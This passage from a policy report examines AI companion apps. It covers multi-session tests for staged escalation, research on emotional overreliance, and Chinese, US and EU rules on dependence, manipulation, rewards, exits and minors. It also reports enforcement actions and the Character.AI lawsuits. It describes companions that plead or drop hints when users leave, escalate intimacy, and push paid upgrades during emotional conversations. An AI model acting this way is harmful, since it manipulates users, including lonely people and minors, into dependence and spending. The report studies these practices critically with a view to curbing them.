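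A test for staged escalation should therefore cover many sessions, with simulated days between them, and run on the complete product, including its memory, levels and notifications. It could use four kinds of simulated user:

| Simulated user | Behaviour over 30 sessions | What testers would count |
|---|---|---|
| Steady friend | Stays friendly and never flirts | Moves towards romance or sex that the companion makes first |
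| Refuser | Declines one such move and doesn't raise it again | Refusals that still hold in later sessions |
| Leaver | Says goodbye promptly and skips some days | Pleas, guilt and suggestive notifications |
| Escalator | Becomes more attached and gives up other plans | Replies that encourage this, and replies that support other relationships |

The steady friend is the most useful for judging how much a product itself contributes to escalation, because CoMPASS mainly measures how models respond when the user pushes for it. Testers should repeat the sessions with teenage personas. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is possible on a large scale, using 48,540 simulated conversations between ten models and teenage or adult users. In tests designed to look for a harmful behaviour, the models avoided it 53.1%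 of the time. However, those tests covered subjects ranging from privacy to learning, and each conversation lasted only six turns.

Simulated users can't become lonely, so companies also need to follow real ones. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users from Hwang and colleagues' survey. Signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or losing confidence in one's own judgement, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' messages, so checking one random message would usually find none.

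About 72 conversations contained signs of overreliance, and about 12 (10.5% of all conversations) showed visible harm. If a company had intervened at every sign of overreliance, at least 60 of its 72 interventions would have been in conversations with no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend graduated responses based on recurring and combined patterns. Open models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, although some behaviours came from so few users that the results may not hold for others.

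Donated chats can only partly replace following people over time. Half of the dated histories covered no more than a few hours, and researchers can't tell from a transcript whether someone has stopped seeing friends. A company could learn more by giving a new version of its companion to a randomly chosen half of consenting adult users, then asking both halves every month how much they enjoy the companion, how hard it is to stop using it and how often they see other people.

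## What do laws and regulators require?

Some jurisdictions already require several safeguards that researchers have barely tested. China regulates companion AI nationally, twelve US states have passed laws on it, and the European Commission has proposed rules to protect minors. Many of these laws also address suicide and sexual content, but the provisions that matter most for escalation govern how a product deepens its bond with users, retains them or charges them for the next stage.

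### Bans on causing dependence

China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are the broadest. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer sustained emotional interaction. Article 8 forbids providers to "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction", in the translation quoted by CNA's *'Like my lover'* (2026). The same clause mentions damage to users' real relationships, but it isn't clear whether a regulator must prove this as well as dependence. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats the damage as an alternative to dependence, while the full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), treats it as part of the same offence. On the Japanese reading, the clause would not protect a user who depends on an AI companion but whose real relationships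 are undamaged.

Article 10 may be easier to apply. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), it bars providers from designing a service to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A memo setting the wait for the girlfriend stage at whatever length hooked the most users would be strong evidence of a breach. The article would be harder to apply to a model that learned from users' ratings to escalate intimacy, because nobody chose dependence as a goal.

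The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would protect only minors. According to Roeingh, Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would apply to general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest companies would also have to monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch a companion on automatically for minors or encourage minors to use it.

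Roeingh points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can produce the behaviour the article targets. The Act is still a proposal and can't become law until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text.

### Bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act protects adults from some manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A company can break these rules without intending the harm.

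The harm requirement is hard to meet. A companion that kept someone chatting for another minute and a half after they said goodbye probably wouldn't meet it, but one that pleaded with a user until they went into debt buying virtual gifts might. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, although a lawyer could try to argue that isolation is a social situation.

China's Article 8 forbids emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests, even if the harm is not significant. It leaves regulators to decide when paying to please a character becomes unreasonable.

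### Points and rewards

Some US state laws come closer to naming level systems. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), lawyers at DLA Piper, compare twelve state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and find that ten give minors extra protection. These protections generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation, dependency and techniques that maximise engagement, such as offering points or rewards, though details vary by state.

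| State | In force | Extra rules for minors? | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | No | Regular reminders for all users |
| California | January 2026 | Yes | Injured users can sue |
| Hawaii | By September 2026 | Yes | No exemption for business chatbots |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Clinical standards for repeated crisis messages |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Chatbots may not claim to be human to anyone |
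| Colorado | 2027 | Yes | Providers must estimate users' ages |
| Georgia | 2027 | Yes | Age estimation, mainly where sexual content is a risk |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Yes | Bans offering minors a bot foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | 2027 | Yes | Cover any bot that simulates human conversation |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No | Disclosure and crisis rules only for the general public |

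Just Security reports that the Oregon and Washington laws address reward loops and messages in which a chatbot acts abandoned, but only when the user is a minor. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expect them to influence enforcement.

California considered restricting rewards for adults as well. An early version of SB 243, its companion chatbot law, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill in 2025. The wording about unpredictable rewards would have applied more clearly to card draws than to intimacy levels.

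### Romance with minors

China forbids companies from offering minors a virtual partner or virtual relative, even with parental permission. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like companion, and the product must have a minor mode in which guardians can block characters, limit spending and see a summary of use.

California's SB 243 is much narrower. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or suggesting that the minor engage in sexual conduct. The law does not stop a character from acting as a 15-year-old's devoted girlfriend within those limits. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that the bill could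 amount to a ban on minors using them.

Connecticut has now adopted a similar test. It could deter companies from offering minors any companion that holds open-ended conversations, since a provider can rarely prove that a language model is incapable of a particular behavior. The "reasonable measures" standard in other states is easier to meet, but it also lets a company keep selling a product that sometimes fails.

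### Reminders and the right to leave

In China, an app must remind any user about the time after every two hours of continuous use. If it detects signs of excessive dependence, it must also show a prominent notice that the replies come from AI. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. California requires the same for known minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Researchers have not yet shown that such reminders reduce dependence.

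EU AI Act rules that have applied since 2 August 2026 require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

China's rule on leaving is better supported by evidence. Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to leave, including by voice or keyword, and forbids them to obstruct a user's exit by continuing the interaction. It would cover the pleas and hints that De Freitas and his colleagues recorded in their audit of farewells. Enforcement would also be fairly simple, because an inspector could say goodbye to a few hundred companion characters and count the replies that prolong the conversation. A friendly "sleep well" shouldn't count as obstruction, but "before you go, I have something to tell you" could.

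### What China changed before the rules took effect

China's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published a draft of the Measures in December 2025. The draft covered any product that simulates a person and interacts emotionally. Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that this could include nearly every public chatbot. The final version narrowed the scope but was stricter about minors.

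| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any emotional interaction with a simulated person | Only sustained emotional interaction |
| Virtual partners for minors | Guardian's permission required for emotional companionship | Banned |
| User clearly raises self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | Provider must help and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
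| Training on users' conversations | Consent required | Separate consent required for sensitive personal information |
| Older users | No imitating their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |

Dropping the human takeover was probably sensible. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The change on training data is more of a loss for anyone worried about escalation. Companies can now train on affectionate conversations that contain no sensitive personal information without getting separate consent. Training on what keeps users happy may be one way models learn to escalate.

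### Inspections and penalties

A Chinese provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches a companion or adds companion features, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the assessment before listing the product. The assessment includes time spent in the app, users' ages, crisis handling and protection of minors. Just Security notes that emotional dependence isn't a separate category, even though it is a central concern of the law.

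The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). If a violation endangers life or health and harm results, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The invented app described earlier would take in that much if 3,000 users bought the $10 shortcut to the girlfriend stage. Regulators can also suspend a service, which is a much greater threat to a provider than the fines.

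California relies more on private lawsuits. Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The maximum fine for a banned practice under the EU's AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but a regulator would first have to show that the practice caused significant harm or was likely to.

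### Enforcement in China

Chinese regulators began acting before the Measures took effect. In spring 2026, reporters from *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested several companion apps and found youth modes that users could skip with one tap, sexual innuendo, and intimate plots that users had to pay to unlock. *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026) reports that officials in Hangzhou then pushed one of the apps, EchoMe, to withdraw from sale and make changes. Another, MoMood, suspended its service in May. When the reporters tried MoMood again in July, it asked users' ages and limited minors to English practice and emotional guidance.

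Not every app complied. Miaowu Xiaoshouji added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. The regulator then announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that the campaign targets suggestive AI characters and that inspectors will also check apps' modes for minors for features that encourage excessive use, such as prompts to tip. An analyst quoted by 冯 puts the number of characters and other AI agents removed in Shanghai at 14,000, though this figure does not show how many users had become dependent.

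The largest companies went further than the rules required. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba removed custom characters from their general-purpose assistants, Doubao and Qwen, in July. Tencent had done the same with Yuanbao in June. The law professor Zhang Linghan told 冯's newspaper that users had created too many characters for the companies to check each one, so closing the whole feature was safer. If the feature had stayed open, a study assistant could have gained an emotional memory and become a companion without the company noticing.

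Romantic companions remained available elsewhere. Just Security reports that ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Maoxiang's minor mode has only four characters, all tutors or teachers, but its privacy policy in July still said only that the app "may" verify ages. The shutdown therefore did more to separate companions from general-purpose assistants than to reduce the supply of companions.

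### Italy, the FTC and the Character.AI cases

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in April 2025. It found that the company had processed users' data without a valid legal basis, had given them inadequate privacy information and had no age checks, though it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age checks Luka added later were inadequate. The decision did not establish that Replika makes people dependent.

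In the United States, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025 to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and manipulative design. They alleged that its characters send intimate messages very early to get users attached, and that the app promotes paid upgrades during emotional or sexual conversations. These remain allegations, and the FTC doesn't have to act on a complaint from outside groups.

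The FTC opened a wider fact-finding inquiry that September. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companions, protect children and make money from engagement. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. The companies' answers could still be valuable, because they may show what the companies knew about the effects of their designs.

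In the best-known court case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. She alleged wrongful death, negligence, defective design and deceptive practices. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed claims about defects in the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction could matter a great deal for level systems if other courts adopt it. A rule that unlocks a kiss after 14 days is part of the design, while the dialogue in the kissing scene looks more like expression.

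In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. Garcia's case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death or whether its design was defective.

### Congress and pre-emption

The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill proposed in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. In August 2026, Just Security was still calling for federal regulation of emotional dependency.

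Congress could also override (pre-empt) state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a national framework to replace many of them. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, and it told officials not to propose overriding those on child safety. That exception would protect most of the companion rules described here, but perhaps not New York's reminders for adults.

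### Where does dependence begin?

The most practical objection to a ban on inducing dependence is that nobody has defined the threshold. Zhang Linghan told *Southern Metropolis Daily* that companies have no measurable standard for what counts as encouraging addiction or for when an emotional user needs human help. Roeingh raises the same problem with the KIDS Act and adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

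Research does not yet provide a threshold for dependence. If a regulator used Kirk and colleagues' dependency profile as the threshold, it would classify even some people who debate policy with a cold chatbot as dependent.

China may use technical standards to fill some of the gaps. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing under which a conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system detects the user's emotions, the results change its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. This would help companies work out whether the rules apply to them, but it wouldn't help them identify when a user had become dependent.

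The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 also want a clearer definition of the services covered, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers (*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 2026).

Rules about particular acts avoid much of this difficulty because an inspector can check whether a character pleads when the user leaves, or whether an app rewards a child for returning every day, without diagnosing anyone. But companies can replace a banned tactic with one legislators didn't foresee. A sensible law could ban the acts with the clearest evidence against them and require companies to monitor for the rest.

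### Free speech

Companies can argue that a character's dialogue is expression, like the text of a novel. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games deserve free-speech protection. A state that banned non-sexual romance between teenagers and AI characters could face a similar challenge. Sexual material is easier to restrict, since the court in 2025 upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages.

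Judge Conway's decision offers a partial answer, but it came early in one case and doesn't bind other courts. Rules on payment, streaks and exits seem legally safer than rules on what a character may say or what feelings it may express. But they wouldn't cover a persona that says "I love you" without a points system. China's rules face less resistance of this kind, but its Measures also ban political content that the authorities consider subversive. Just Security concludes that the United States shouldn't copy them wholesale.

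### Age checks and privacy

A rule for minors works only if the provider can identify them, which may require collecting information from every user. EchoMe's planned new version would make adults verify their real names. Someone using a companion to explore their sexuality may reasonably fear that a leak would connect their identity to their conversations. Age estimation, which Colorado and Georgia require in some form, can be less intrusive, but it will misclassify some adults as minors and some minors as adults.

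Children can also get round strict checks. Just Security notes that Chinese minors can register with an adult's identity or phone number, despite the country's national ID system. Imperfect checks can still be worthwhile where the risk is sexual content, but the case for them is weaker when a character only helps with homework. Georgia's law reflects this by limiting age estimation to cases where it is proportionate to the risk of sexual material.

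### People who lose their companion

The Chinese shutdowns hurt some of the people who relied on these products most. 中国新闻周刊's *擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman whose boyfriend died in a car accident in late June. To help her through the grief, she built a character with his cloned voice and their shared memories. Four days after finishing it, she learned that the feature would close and felt that she had lost him again. Another user had turned to a character when her family, studies and friendships were going badly and people around her dismissed her complaints.

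These accounts show that a rule meant to prevent gradual harm can cause immediate distress, though they don't show that the companions were good for their users in the long run. The Measures give users a right to copy their chat history and require advance notice when a service closes, but set no minimum notice period. Doubao gave less than two weeks' notice, though it kept the data available until 15 October. A longer transition for adults would have cost the companies little, and the ban on romance with minors did not require them to end adults' relationships so quickly.

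Some people had also paid for what they lost. 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, found a complaint from a self-described minor who had bought virtual currency to unlock a character they had created. The app then restricted the character without warning while changing its service to comply with the rules. A ban on selling romance to minors would have protected this user before the purchase, but a refund would have been more useful once they had paid.

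### Are adults left unprotected?

A Just Security article argues that US law neglects adults because it concentrates on children and suicide. An older widower can also become dependent on an AI companion, and US consumer law against unfair or deceptive practices will help him only if someone can show that the company misled or unfairly harmed him. The article proposes regulating emotional dependency as a risk for users of every age.

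Many adults would object, with good reason, to a government deciding how much they may love a character. The evidence that companions cause lasting harm to the average adult is weak. Protecting adults from specific tactics is easier to justify, since a ban on companions pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye would leave adults free to have any relationship they like.

董 and 汪 criticise China's Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose also considering people's mental state. This would include a depressed 30-year-old whom age limits don't cover. But it could require a companion company to collect or infer very sensitive health information about its users, so any such system would need strict limits on how else the company could use that information.

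### One level system under three regimes

In the invented app described earlier, a user reaches the girlfriend stage after chatting daily for 14 days, or sooner by buying points. The table assumes that the romance is not sexually explicit and that the app's operator knows each user's age.

| Regime | Adult | 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| China | Levels and payment can be lawful, but not if the company designs them to cause dependence or uses emotional manipulation to sell points | The girlfriend stage is illegal |
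| US: California | No specific rule on the levels or payments | Levels and the girlfriend stage remain possible, with AI disclosure and break reminders |
| US: Oregon and Washington, from January 2027 | No specific ban on rewards | Restrictions on rewards and abandonment messages could rule out parts of the design |
| EU: AI Act | Probably lawful unless the app manipulates users in a way likely to cause significant harm | The same test, but the app must not exploit the user's age |
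| EU: KIDS Act, if adopted | Not covered | The company would have to remove features likely to create emotional dependence |

The reminders would have almost no effect here, because time limits target long sessions and this app encourages short daily visits. If each message and reply took half a minute, an adult could send the 25 messages that earn points each day in under 13 minutes. The user could complete the entire 14-day courtship, 175 minutes in all, without triggering China's two-hour reminder.

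The price of a relationship upgrade matters less legally than how the app sells it. If the character cries because the user can't afford to become her boyfriend, that could count in China as emotional manipulation leading to an unreasonable decision. In the EU, one $10 payment is unlikely to count as significant harm, but repeated payments that left someone unable to pay the rent might.

Calling the product a game might exempt it in some US states. Most of the state laws exempt narrow video-game features, and California's exemption covers characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about mental health or sexually explicit conduct. A dating simulation with fixed dialogue could qualify, but the invented app wouldn't if its girlfriend character could also ask about the user's day at school.

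The KIDS Act's memory rule might restrict the app even if its levels created no dependence. The rule covers analysis of a minor's earlier conversations as well as the information in them. An affection score is arguably such an analysis, because the app derives it from past chats and uses it to set how warmly the character behaves. A company could try to keep using the score to unlock outfits but make the character equally warm at every level.

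A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date may still get the adult version. In California, the main protections for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age. China's rules require providers to take effective measures to identify minors, but a child who uses a parent's ID number could still reach the girlfriend stage in two weeks, or sooner by paying with the parent's credit card.
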